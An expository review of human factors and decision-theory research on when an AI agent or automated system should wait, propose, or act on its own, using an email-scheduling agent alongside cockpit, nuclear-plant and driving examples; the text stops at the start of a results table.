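# Who should decide when an AI agent takes over a task

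## The choice between waiting, proposing and acting

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person by operating other software. It may read and answer mail, edit a calendar, buy things, or write and run code. An agent can wait for the person to hand over a task, offer to take it, or start on its own initiative. An agent that offers to take a task or starts it without being asked to do that task is called proactive, and several proactive agents are already on sale. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined the choice between these arrangements since the 1970s, mostly with pilots' tasks and mostly under the names "adaptable" and "adaptive" automation.

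Suppose a client emails to move Thursday's call to three o'clock, when the user already has a medical appointment. In a handbook chapter on systems that adapt to their users, Jameson named email and appointment scheduling as typical routine tasks for such systems to take over.

An agent that waits leaves the message alone until the user spots the clash and asks for help. An agent that proposes will draft a reply offering the client four o'clock and send it only if the user approves, which is called consent. Under a veto, the agent announces that the reply will go out in ten minutes and sends it unless the user objects. In a forced handover, the agent takes over the task without asking: it sends the reply, changes the calendar and tells the user afterwards.

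The agent could write the same reply to the client whether it needs the user's consent or the user only has a veto. But if the user is away from the desk and doesn't respond, the decision stays with the user when consent is required and passes to the agent when the user only has a veto.

### Five decisions in one

The question "Who decides?" covers several decisions that a designer can assign separately. Someone has to notice the need, start the work, set its scope, be able to stop it, and take the task back at the end.

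Two nuclear plant designs divide these decisions between people and software in different ways. *Adaptive Automation*, a review by O'Hara and Higgins (2020) for the US nuclear regulator, describes a NuScale reactor design in which software monitors the boron in the reactor. When the concentration needs changing, the software alerts the operators and recommends an action, which they can accept, modify or reject, so they decide whether the work starts and what it covers. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, the operators choose between manual, semi-automated and automatic operation, but the system returns to manual on its own if the reactor or turbine shuts down abruptly. The designers also fixed part of the scope in advance. Even in automatic operation, the system cannot change a safety system and instead prompts the operators to do it by hand.

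Scope matters at least as much for the email agent. A user who types "fix Thursday" has started the work, but if the agent then cancels the medical appointment, the agent has chosen the scope. The user might instead give the agent a standing permission, which is approval in advance for a class of actions, such as moving internal meetings. The agent then starts each job within limits the user set, perhaps months earlier.

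Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, noted that earlier work dealt mainly with what should engage automation rather than what should disengage it, although autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly had caused accidents. They also distinguished who is assigned a task from who is responsible for its outcome and who has authority over how it proceeds. The agent may write to the client, for example, but the user still has to answer for a missed call. Moving from consent to veto shifts authority over the task without changing who is assigned to it.

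### Adaptable and adaptive automation

With adaptable automation, only the person changes the level or scope of automation during the work, while adaptive automation can change its own. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, gives the aircraft autopilot as an example of adaptable automation, since the pilot can adjust it at any time. An adaptive autopilot might switch itself on when the pilot's steering deteriorates. Switching automation on is called invocation, whether the person or the system does it. A trigger is the condition that makes an adaptive system change who does a task. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, list the usual candidates for triggers: critical events, the operator's measured performance, models of the operator, physiological signals, and combinations of these.

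Raja Parasuraman traces the idea to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960, in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a history by people who took part in it. The engineer William Rouse gave the idea a mathematical form in the mid-1970s. In *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (1976), Rouse, Chu and colleagues treated pilot and computer as two imperfect servers that share one queue of tasks and communicate imperfectly. They wanted the division of work to change with the situation without causing conflict between the two, and they asked when to turn the computer on or off.

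Queueing theory offers a possible rule for when an agent should start and stop work. If switching a server on and off carries a penalty, then according to one result it is best to leave the server off until the backlog exceeds some number M, and then run it until the backlog falls to a lower number m. The gap between the two numbers prevents constant switching. In that result, m is zero unless it is best never to switch the server off. An email agent following this rule might start when forty messages are waiting and stop when none are left.

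Rouse later argued that the machine would probably have to start the change, since the person who needs help already has too much to do (1988, quoted in Prinzel, 2003, *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*). This is still the basic argument for adaptive automation, but it is a good one only if the machine can tell when the person is overloaded.

The pair of terms came from research on office software. Feigh and colleagues credit the distinction to Reinhard Oppermann, who edited the 1994 book *Adaptive User Support*. His own example in the book, the Flexcel software, already combined the two approaches. Users could modify the program to suit themselves, and the program also proposed modifications.

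The psychologist Mark Scerbo applied the distinction to automation in papers from 1996 and 2001. As Bailey and colleagues restate it, only the user starts changes in an adaptable system, while both the user and the system can start them in a truly adaptive one. A US Navy research programme on cockpits drew a similar distinction. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, defined adaptive automation as able to invoke itself "with or without the explicit consent" of the operator. By that definition, an agent that asks before acting is still adaptive, because the machine determines when to ask.

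Other authors use "adaptive" whether the system or the operator triggers the change. O'Hara and Higgins treat an operator's command as one more type of trigger, and every nuclear application they found was of that type. Feigh and colleagues also discuss both kinds, and call human request the "simplest and original" method. In *Teaming With Technology*, a meta-analysis of 35 studies, Johnson (2025) counted switching by either the system or the user as "adaptive" and compared it with fixed automation or manual work.

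How a review defines "adaptive" affects what its findings mean. If a review finds that adaptive automation reduces workload, but participants pressed a button to switch the automation in half of the systems it counts as adaptive, the finding may only mean that automation people can switch works better than automation they can't. It would provide little evidence about who should do the switching. Answering that question requires experiments that hold the automation constant and vary who controls it. In 2013, Hancock and colleagues still listed the merits of system-based and user-based adaptation as unresolved.

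### Levels of automation

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation in 1978. In the version that Prinzel reprints, the computer offers no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a complete set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

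| Arrangement | Who detects the clash | What releases the reply | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | User | User's request | Any, once the user has asked |
| Proposing (consent) | Agent | User's approval | 5 |
| Acting unless stopped (veto) | Agent | User's silence | 6 |
| Acting, then reporting (forced handover) | Agent | Agent's own decision | 7 |

The scale has no level for waiting, because it describes how much say the person has once a task is under way. An agent that waits for a user to ask for help can then work at level 5 or at level 9.

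A level is also different from a rule for changing levels. If the user sets the agent to level 5 for clients and level 7 for colleagues, and changes these settings from time to time, the automation is adaptable. If the agent moves itself from level 5 to level 7 when unread mail piles up, the automation is adaptive, though the levels are the same in both cases.

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension, the kind of work the machine does. Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, lists their four stages as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For the email agent these are reading the message, finding the clash, settling on four o'clock and sending the reply. Each stage can have its own level, so an agent might read everything unasked but need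 approval to send anything.

Wickens combined the two dimensions into the degree of automation, which rises as the machine gains authority and as its work extends further towards action. He used it to study the common belief that more automation improves routine performance and worsens the response to failures.

### Workload, situation awareness and trust

Most of the experiments score an arrangement by how well people perform and by three further quantities, each with its own standard measures.

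Workload is the mental demand of the work on the person. The most common measure is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After a session the participant rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and performance, where a high number means a poor result. In the full version the participant also goes through all fifteen pairs of these and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a participant picks an item becomes its weight, and the score is the weighted average:

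score = (sum of weight × rating) / 15

Suppose someone sorting a bad morning's mail rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The score is 970/15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons that set the weights and take the plain average, here about 48. Scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same version. People also give the ratings at the end, so a frantic minute in an otherwise quiet half hour can have little effect on the score.

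Researchers estimate mental workload by adding a second task, on which performance drops as the main work gets harder, or by measuring signals such as heart rate and brain activity. Bailey and colleagues point out that physiological signals have an advantage when someone is supervising a machine, because that person may be thinking hard without pressing any buttons.

Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1988 as perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. In the email case, the user sees that two appointments overlap, understands that the medical one took weeks to get, and foresees that a call at four will run into the school pick-up. Endsley also devised the usual test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the screens, and asks questions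 such as what the altitude is, which system is failing, or which aircraft will be in conflict in two minutes. The answers are then checked against the simulator's record. An advantage of SAGAT is that it doesn't rely on people's own sense of how aware they are. But it does depend on memory, so a person who knows exactly where to look something up may score badly and still work well.

Trust is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers usually ask about it with a questionnaire. A widely used one, by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury, has twelve statements, such as that the system is dependable, which participants rate on a seven-point scale. The answers show only the participants' attitude. To find out whether that attitude is deserved, researchers have to compare the answers with reliance, meaning what participants do when the machine is right and when it is wrong.

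Suppose the email agent makes 100 proposals and 90 are good. A user who accepts all 100 lets ten mistakes through. A user who accepts only 60 of the good ones catches every mistake but redoes 30 pieces of good work. Both might give the same rating on the trust questionnaire. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the machine is, so measuring it requires both the rate of accepting bad proposals and the rate of rejecting good ones. Johnson grouped trust scales and appropriate reliance under a single outcome called "trust", and an average over such a group can hide a case where people liked the machine more but used it worse.

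### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Many of the experiments use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, software that Raymond Comstock and Ruth Arnegard published at NASA in 1992. It puts a simplified cockpit on one screen and gives the participant several jobs at once. In the tracking task, participants use a joystick to keep a drifting marker centred on a display. In the monitoring task, they watch lights and gauges and respond when one goes out of range. In the resource management task, they switch pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at their target levels while fuel drains away and pumps break down. The full battery also includes radio messages.

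The appeal for researchers is that they can automate one job, leave the others manual, change who does what mid-session, and make the automation fail when they choose. Rouse and colleagues had built something similar in 1976, with a joystick, a mapped route, and dials whose needles pointed down when a subsystem failed.

The participants are often students; Bailey and colleagues used 40 undergraduates in their first experiment. The tasks also differ from office work in ways that matter for AI agents. Tracking errors grow within seconds, but most calendar clashes can wait an hour. The automation's mistakes also have no effect outside the simulation, whereas an agent's mistaken email reaches the client.

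The tasks in such a battery also affect one another. Morrison describes an experiment in the Navy programme that paired a tracking task with a classification task. When the researchers made the tracking marker move faster, tracking did not change significantly, but classification improved. The participants had apparently switched to a different way of steering. Morrison and his co-authors concluded that several simultaneous tasks are best understood as one complex task. An experimenter who automates the tracking therefore has to score the fuel and gauge tasks as well.

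## Theory: when a machine should act, ask or do nothing

When an agent detects a clash in a user's calendar, it is unclear whether the user wants the agent to act. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, handles this by comparing the average value of each option. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, an experimental scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can start a task.

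Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or make an appointment. It did this with a text classifier that Horvitz's team had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut could then wait for the user to click its icon, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar without asking and fill in a draft appointment.

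### Horvitz's rule

The user either has the goal or doesn't, and in each case the software either acts or doesn't. That makes four outcomes, and each gets a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, then

value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of not acting = p × u(don't act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(don't act, unwanted)

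The software should act when the value of acting is higher. Write B for what a wanted action gains compared with doing nothing, and C for what an unwanted action loses. The two values are then equal at

p* = C / (B + C)

and acting is better whenever p is above p*. If a mistake costs as much as a success gains, the threshold is one half. If it costs four times as much, the threshold is 0.80.

The threshold depends on the user's circumstances. It rises when the user is absorbed in another task, because an unwanted calendar window bothers them more, and falls when they have a large screen, because the window bothers them less. It also falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without help is worse for them. A busy person is often both hurried and absorbed, which lowers the threshold for one reason and raises it for the other. Someone has to estimate how bad the unwanted window and the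 lack of help would each be before the formula can be used.

Asking is a third option. A question usually bothers someone who doesn't want help less than an unwanted action would, but it is slightly worse than simply getting help for someone who does want it. This creates two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and a higher one between asking and acting. If a user ignored LookOut's question, the animated character on the screen made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, so silence counted as a refusal, as it does under consent.

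LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't find a date in a message, it opened a view of the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, not Horvitz's. The email agent is deciding whether to move the client's call to four o'clock. If the user wants the change, moving the call saves B = 10 minutes. If the user doesn't, apologising and rearranging take C = 40 minutes. Asking takes k = 1 minute whatever the answer. If the agent can't ask, it should act when p, the probability that the user wants the change, is above 40/50 = 0.80.

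Suppose first that the user always answers correctly. Asking takes a minute and gains 10 minutes if the user wants the change, so its expected value is pB − k. This is better than doing nothing when p is above k/B = 0.10. Acting without asking saves the minute but risks the 40-minute mistake, so it is better than asking only when (1 − p)C is less than k, which means p is above 1 − k/C = 0.975. The agent should therefore ask whenever p is between 0.10 and 0.975.

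Now suppose the user has got used to pressing "approve" and wrongly approves 90% of unwanted actions. Asking is then worth

pB − 0.9(1 − p)C − k = 46p − 37 minutes

Asking is better than doing nothing only above p = 0.804. But acting is already better than asking above p = 0.75, so asking is never the best option. The agent should do nothing below p = 0.80 and act above it, as it would if it couldn't ask.

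| Probability that the user wants the change | Do nothing | Act | Ask, careful user | Ask, careless user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0 | −37.5 | −0.5 | −34.7 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −15 | 4 | −14 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 7 | −0.2 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.5 |

(Values are average minutes saved.)

Careless approval has this effect because asking is better than acting only in that it gives the user a chance to catch an unwanted action. At p = 0.80, one action in five is unwanted, and the careless user catches a tenth of those. Each catch saves 40 minutes, so asking saves 0.8 minutes on average, less than the 1 minute it takes. With these numbers, asking is not worthwhile at any value of p unless the user catches more than one in eight unwanted actions. An undo button might help such a user more. If reversing a mistaken change took 5 minutes instead of 40, the agent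 could act above p = 0.33, provided the user noticed the mistake.

The 90% is made up, and only records of deployed agents can show how often users really approve without looking. But there is reason to expect users to become more careless as agents improve. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a battlefield simulation by Rovira and colleagues in which a decision aid recommended which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time. Participants' decisions were much less accurate when its advice was wrong, especially with the more reliable aid. If the same holds for email, users will check least carefully when the agent is usually right.

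Wrong information did not cause this damage when the aid only listed the possible pairings, with facts such as distances, and left the choice to the participant. An email agent could likewise show the free slots on Thursday and let the user pick one. Picking a slot takes longer than pressing "approve", but the user has to read the options to do it.

### When authority should pass to the machine

Under Horvitz's rule, the machine chooses whether to ask. Many designers of aircraft and industrial plants instead start from the principle that the person must always have final authority over the automation. In a handbook chapter, *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control* (2003), Toshiyuki Inagaki of the University of Tsukuba argued that this principle can't be right in every situation.

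His main example is an engine failure during takeoff. Each takeoff has a decision speed, V1, which depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and the runway length. Below V1 the pilot should abort the takeoff, and from V1 on the pilot should continue and then make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but near V1 the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin stopping the aircraft.

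In Inagaki's model, the engine alert can be false. The pilot can also hesitate or misjudge the situation, since a blown tyre or a bird strike may look like an engine failure. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. Inagaki calculated the expected loss once an alert has sounded, and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might be unable to tell whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the situation.

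The display may be part of the problem. "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and the pilot has to work out which applies. Inagaki's analysis shows that pilots could keep authority throughout only with a different display, such as one that reads "Go" or "Abort". But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

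The argument depends on features that most office work lacks. The pilot must choose within seconds, and delay is itself a costly choice.

The best arrangement also depends on what the designer wants to minimise. Inagaki's chapter reports computer simulations of an emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. They compared consent, veto, and acting first and informing the operator afterwards (levels 5, 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). The veto gave the shortest expected completion time, but acting first put the least mental load on the operator.

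### Missing actions and wrong actions

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that machine intervention works differently when a person fails to act than when a person does the wrong thing. Their example of a failure to act is a driver who doesn't brake when the car ahead slows sharply. Their example of a wrong action is a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster car is coming up from behind.

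For the missing action, they compare a warning with automatic braking:

P(accident prevented by warning) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

P(accident prevented by braking) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

If the system detects 95% of dangers and 99% of failures to brake, and 70% of drivers respond in time (again, invented numbers), the warning prevents 66% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. Automatic braking can never do worse on this measure, because a warning also depends on the driver responding. This follows from the set-up and doesn't show that automatic braking is better overall, because both systems will also react, equally often, to dangers that aren't there. A false warning is annoying and reduces trust, but a false emergency stop may cause a rear-end collision. A designer would need to estimate these harms too in order to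 apply Horvitz's rule.

Preventing a lane change is harder for the machine. It can easily tell whether a driver is pressing the brake, but it has to guess whether a driver is about to change lanes, perhaps from glances at the side mirror. Inagaki and Sheridan consider three responses. The car can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver can still push through ("soft protection"), or ignore the steering for a while ("hard protection"). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but if the machine is wrong about the danger, it blocks a safe lane change.

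In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes. The simulated system made no errors, so the drivers weren't reacting to mistakes they had seen. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, and resist one that stops them from doing what they want. This seems plausible, because a driver who hasn't noticed the car ahead would presumably have braked if they had, while a driver who turns the wheel has a reason for turning it and may think the machine has failed to detect something. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, adds that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection even though it prevents fewer errors.

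An email agent can encounter both kinds of error. The user may forget to answer the client, or may be about to accept an invitation that clashes with the medical appointment. For the invitation, soft protection would mean showing a notice with a button to accept anyway, and hard protection would mean refusing to send the acceptance. Forgotten messages are harder to handle than a driver's failure to brake, because almost nobody wants to hit the car in front, but people often leave an email unanswered on purpose. An agent that treats every silence as an oversight will sometimes override a deliberate decision, and the user may then object as strongly as the drivers did.

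### Effort, surprise and blame

Rouse argues for letting the machine initiate the takeover because delegating takes effort that an overloaded person can't spare. Experimenters have compared human and machine invocation partly to measure that effort. Users can make some of the decisions when less busy by giving a standing permission, but they then have to foresee the cases it will cover.

Letting the machine decide when to take over can create work as well. Inagaki points out that if the computer that switches the automation on can fail, operators may have to watch it all the time on top of their other tasks. Operators may also confuse the condition under which an adaptive system takes over with a slightly different one, and then be surprised when it takes over or when it doesn't. Human factors researchers call these events automation surprises. In 1994, Charles Billings and David Woods criticised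 adaptive automation, arguing that it could make systems less predictable.

At worst, the person and the machine work against each other. Inagaki cites the crash of an Airbus at Nagoya in 1994. The pilot had accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then decided to land anyway without properly cancelling the command. When the pilot pushed downwards, the autopilot responded with a stronger command to climb, and the pilot pushed harder. The pilot had started the automation, so letting only people start it would not have prevented the conflict. The pilot also needed an easy way to take back control.

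More communication can reduce surprises. Joel Greenstein and Mark Revesman compared systems where the operator tells the computer about planned actions with systems where the computer predicts them from a model of the operator. Telling the computer gave a more precise understanding and better situation awareness, but could add to the operator's workload. Prediction may add no workload, but can surprise the operator when the model is wrong. Designers of AI agents face much the same choice between having the agent ask the user and having it guess.

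Machine invocation also makes it harder to say who is to blame. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with a car that decides on its own to brake. Inagaki and Sheridan reply that if a driver had too little time to decide and act, it may be unwise to hold the driver responsible merely because the driver formally had full authority. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports that Pritchett sees a similar problem in aviation, a gap between authority and responsibility in current rules. This gap can be wide for an email agent, because the user may never have seen the message that led the agent to take over.

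### Estimating the costs and probabilities

A designer needs numbers for B, C, k and p to use Horvitz's rule. Tao An's *When Should the Agent Speak?* (2026) surveys research on when always-on assistants, such as smart glasses, should step in. It organises that research around a rule much like Horvitz's, that the assistant should step in only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm of interrupting.

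An found two bodies of research that hardly cite each other. From 1999 to 2017, researchers on "interruptibility" rigorously worked out the burden of interruptions, but the software of the time couldn't do much for people once it had interrupted them. The agents of 2024 to 2026 can do far more, but their designers have considered only separate parts of that burden, such as penalties for false alarms, mental load, social awkwardness or computing time, and nobody has combined them.

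An sees the lack of an agreed measure of success as the main obstacle. Health apps can learn when to prompt people by randomising the prompts and checking each one against a validated short-term outcome. General assistants have no such outcome. An proposes a benchmark that explicitly penalises interruptions, and used 131.5 hours of labelled data to check that its scoring could distinguish between policies. This doesn't yet show which policy is better for users.

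Designers could instead count how often users accept an agent's offers, which is easy to measure but can overstate how satisfied users are. The user in the worked example who approved nearly everything would seem very satisfied. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of methods and evaluation, that acceptance rates alone can't show whether a deployed agent is useful.

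*PRISM* (2026) separates the probability that the user needs help from the probability that the user would accept it. In its version of the rule, the agent should offer help when

P(accept) ≥ F / (F + P(need) × M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missed help. If a false alarm costs four times as much as missed help, the threshold is 0.80 when the need is certain and about 0.89 when it is fifty-fifty. Separating the two is useful, because people sometimes need help they would refuse. The formula multiplies the probabilities as if they were independent, though, and someone who needs help is presumably more likely to accept it.

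The probabilities can be badly off. They are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the cases to which a model gives 80% turn out as predicted. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested models that return a decision and a confidence, in a setting where a wrong automatic action costs as much as ten human reviews. The formula 1 − k/C from the worked example gives a threshold of 0.9. With this threshold, the cost per item was 0.248 for a well-calibrated model, close to the 0.234 achieved by tuning the threshold on data, and 0.99 for a poorly calibrated one. If one review counts as a cost of 1, 0.99 is about the same as having a person review everything.

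Temperature scaling, a common way to correct poorly calibrated confidence, divides the model's log-odds by a number fitted to past data. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) applied it to the part of an agent that decides when to offer help. The fitted number was about 3.27, which lowers a raw confidence of 95% to about 71%. With the costs in the worked example and a careless user, that correction would change the right choice from acting to doing nothing. But the correction is incomplete. For the poorly calibrated model in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, it reduced the cost only from 0.99 to 0.79.

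It is less clear how much the exact threshold matters. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, moving the threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 changed F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and unwanted suggestions, by less than three points. A threshold chosen with four language models lost only 0.4 points on average when applied to a fifth. By contrast, *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) found that one model lost 28 points when it ran at another model's threshold. The losses probably differ because the first test changed the language model behind a fixed decision component, while the second changed the component that produces the probabilities. F1 also gives false alarms and misses equal weight, so a stable score can hide a large change in overall harm when an unwanted action is four times as bad as a missed one.

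In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, the model that was best at ranking moments by need for help was also the worst calibrated. If a designer chose it for its ranking and then applied Horvitz's formula to its probabilities, the agent could act far too often or far too rarely.

### What the rule leaves out

Even accurate probabilities cover only the possibilities that the model includes. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, argue that an agent can be confident and well calibrated while its model of the task leaves out something important. The email agent may be right 95% of the time about whether users want to resolve a clash. But if it doesn't know about a dispute with this client, its estimate won't account for the risk that moving the call could look like an insult. Asking can help here even when p is high, because the user may mention the dispute.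 The worked example undervalues asking in such cases because it assumes the user can only answer yes or no.

Horvitz's basic formula also compares acting now with not acting, but an agent that stays silent can still act later. Tang and colleagues call the benefit of being able to act later the option value of waiting. If the client needs an answer by Wednesday, the agent can wait until Tuesday in case the user deals with the message, and will lose little if the user doesn't. LookOut included a simple form of waiting. Horvitz's team found that users took longer to start scheduling after opening longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages.

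Lost skill is hard to include because it builds up over many decisions. Each time an agent handles a calendar clash, the user misses a little practice, but too little to change any single choice. After a year the user may no longer know the calendar well enough to catch a bad proposal, which makes approval more careless and asking less useful. Tang and colleagues add long-term benefit to the user as a separate term in their formula, but someone still has to estimate it. O'Hara and Higgins note that researchers have promoted adaptive automation as a remedy for fading manual skills and complacency, since it can hand work back to the person. An agent that only takes tasks over would not have this benefit.

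For a similar reason, regulators in Japan worried that drivers would stop paying attention if cars braked for them. Inagaki replied that the risk depends on the system. Drivers see cruise control working every day and can use the attention it frees for something else, but an emergency brake activates rarely and for only a few seconds, so they gain little by relying on it. An email agent is much more like cruise control, because its user also sees it working regularly and can attend to something else.

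Accountability is hard to fit into a formula that weighs every consideration against the others. Under Horvitz's rule, an agent should act if it is confident enough that acting will help, whether or not anyone has authorised it. Tang and colleagues treat permission as a fixed limit. Their model keeps a record of what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when, and only a verified act by the user can change that record. If the user accepts ten offers to move internal meetings, the agent can become more confident that the user likes such offers, but it does not gain standing permission to move meetings without asking. Kaur and colleagues borrow a related idea from research on employees who take initiative, which is that initiative is welcome where mistakes are easy to correct and becomes overreach where it goes beyond the person's role.

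The utilities could in principle include the value people place on control, since they can cover anything the user cares about. They would then have to depend on who acted as well as on what happened, because the same calendar change may please a user who asked for it and irritate one who didn't. The simulator drivers resisted a system that never made a mistake, so a designer who counted only accidents would have misjudged what they wanted. LookOut let users set the utilities themselves or choose the two thresholds directly. This gives users control over how readily the agent acts, though the agent still picks the moment. But a user who sets the threshold for action at 90% gets the intended behaviour only if the agent is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90% confidence.

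## Experiments in which the machine chooses the moment

LookOut predicted from a message whether its user would want help. Most builders of adaptive automation have instead tried to detect when a person is overloaded or performing badly. They hoped the machine could take on work at busy times and leave it to the person the rest of the time, so that the person stayed alert and in practice.

It is hard to show that letting the machine choose when to help improves performance. If people do better with such a system than with no help, the help is useful, but its timing may have contributed nothing. Constant help is a fairer comparison, but intermittent help may keep people attentive regardless of when it comes. To test the timing itself, an experimenter has to give some participants the same amount of help at moments unrelated to their needs, and few have done so.

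### What sets off the help

The simplest trigger for automation is a critical event. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) gives the example of an air defence system that activates all of an aircraft's defences when a certain weapon-delivery sequence begins. With this kind of trigger, designers have to foresee every event that matters, and the automation starts whether or not the person is coping.

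A system can also score the person's work and step in when the score falls below a set level, so someone who is doing well gets no help. But as O'Hara and Higgins point out, performance has to decline before the help arrives. The software also needs the right answers to score the work. In a simulation it has them, because the same program placed the targets, but an email agent often doesn't.

Task load is the amount of work, such as the number of targets on a screen or unread messages in an inbox. Software can count it and act before performance drops, but a load that overwhelms one person may suit another. The load can also be too low. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, which discusses workload generally, links severe drops in performance to both extremes. A system based on this finding would sometimes hand work back to the person.

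Physiological signals such as heart rate and brain activity might reveal overload before a person makes mistakes. But these signals also respond to emotion, speech and movement, differ between people, and can change within seconds. Imants and de Greef (2014) tested eye measurements in simulated air traffic control. Some measurements showed which task a participant was doing and others showed workload, but none showed both.

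A designer can instead use a model that predicts when the work will become too much. The system then needs no sensors, but it assumes that everyone becomes overloaded at the same point.

Combining triggers may make up for some of these weaknesses. Ting and colleagues (2010) combined heart and brain signals to decide how much of a simulated cabin air system to automate. Participants performed better and felt less strain than with automation that responded to errors. Few other studies have compared triggers directly, and O'Hara and Higgins concluded that there was too little research to recommend any of them.

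### Flicker around a threshold

Every trigger except a discrete event needs a threshold, and a measurement that hovers around the threshold will switch the help on and off repeatedly. Suppose the software helps whenever its estimate of workload is above 60, and the readings over six seconds are 58, 62, 59, 63, 58 and 61. The help switches on or off five times. O'Hara and Higgins compare this with "chattering" alarms in power plants, which start and stop as a reading drifts around the alarm's set point.

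One remedy is to use two thresholds, for example to switch on above 70 and off below 50. The queueing rule for starting and stopping a server has a gap between its thresholds for the same reason. Another remedy, which Taylor and colleagues suggest, is to wait briefly before each change to see whether the new state lasts.

If a busy spell lasts T minutes and the system waits d minutes before responding, the person works without help for d/T of the spell. If the system waits as long before switching off, the help continues for d minutes after the spell ends. In a six-minute spell, a ten-second wait leaves the person without help for less than 3% of the time, and a three-minute wait for half of it.

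O'Hara and Higgins found almost no evidence to help designers decide how to set a threshold or how long a setting should last before it can change again.

### Help compared with no help

In an experiment by Wilson and Russell (2007), participants controlled four simulated drones and picked out targets to bomb. Software estimated their workload from brain, heart and eye signals. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system gave them more time to judge each target and faster access to messages about the drones' condition. Performance improved by 50%.

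That is a large gain, but O'Hara and Higgins note that the only comparison was with no aid. People who get more time to look at a target will probably identify it better, whatever their brain activity. The experiment shows that the software could work from live signals and that the aid was useful, but not that the signals were a good guide to when to give it.

A comparison with non-adaptive automation can also mislead if the two systems give different kinds of help. Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2012) found that drivers in a simulator kept to their lane better with an adaptive system than with a non-adaptive one. But the adaptive system alerted drivers when they drifted, while the other only displayed the car's position, so drivers may have done better simply because alerts work better than displays.

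### Adaptive help compared with fixed help

Parasuraman and colleagues included both comparisons. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 each ran twelve five-minute missions with a simulated drone and a robot ground vehicle. They identified the targets the drone found, steered the ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio calls, and pressed the space bar when they noticed an icon move on a map. Eight icons moved in each mission, four in each half.

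The aid identified the drone's targets. In one condition it never came on. In the second, which the researchers call static automation, it came on halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition it came on halfway only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four moves. These are the average results:

| | No aid | Aid at halfway for everyone | Aid at halfway if score was low |
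| --- | --- | --- | --- |
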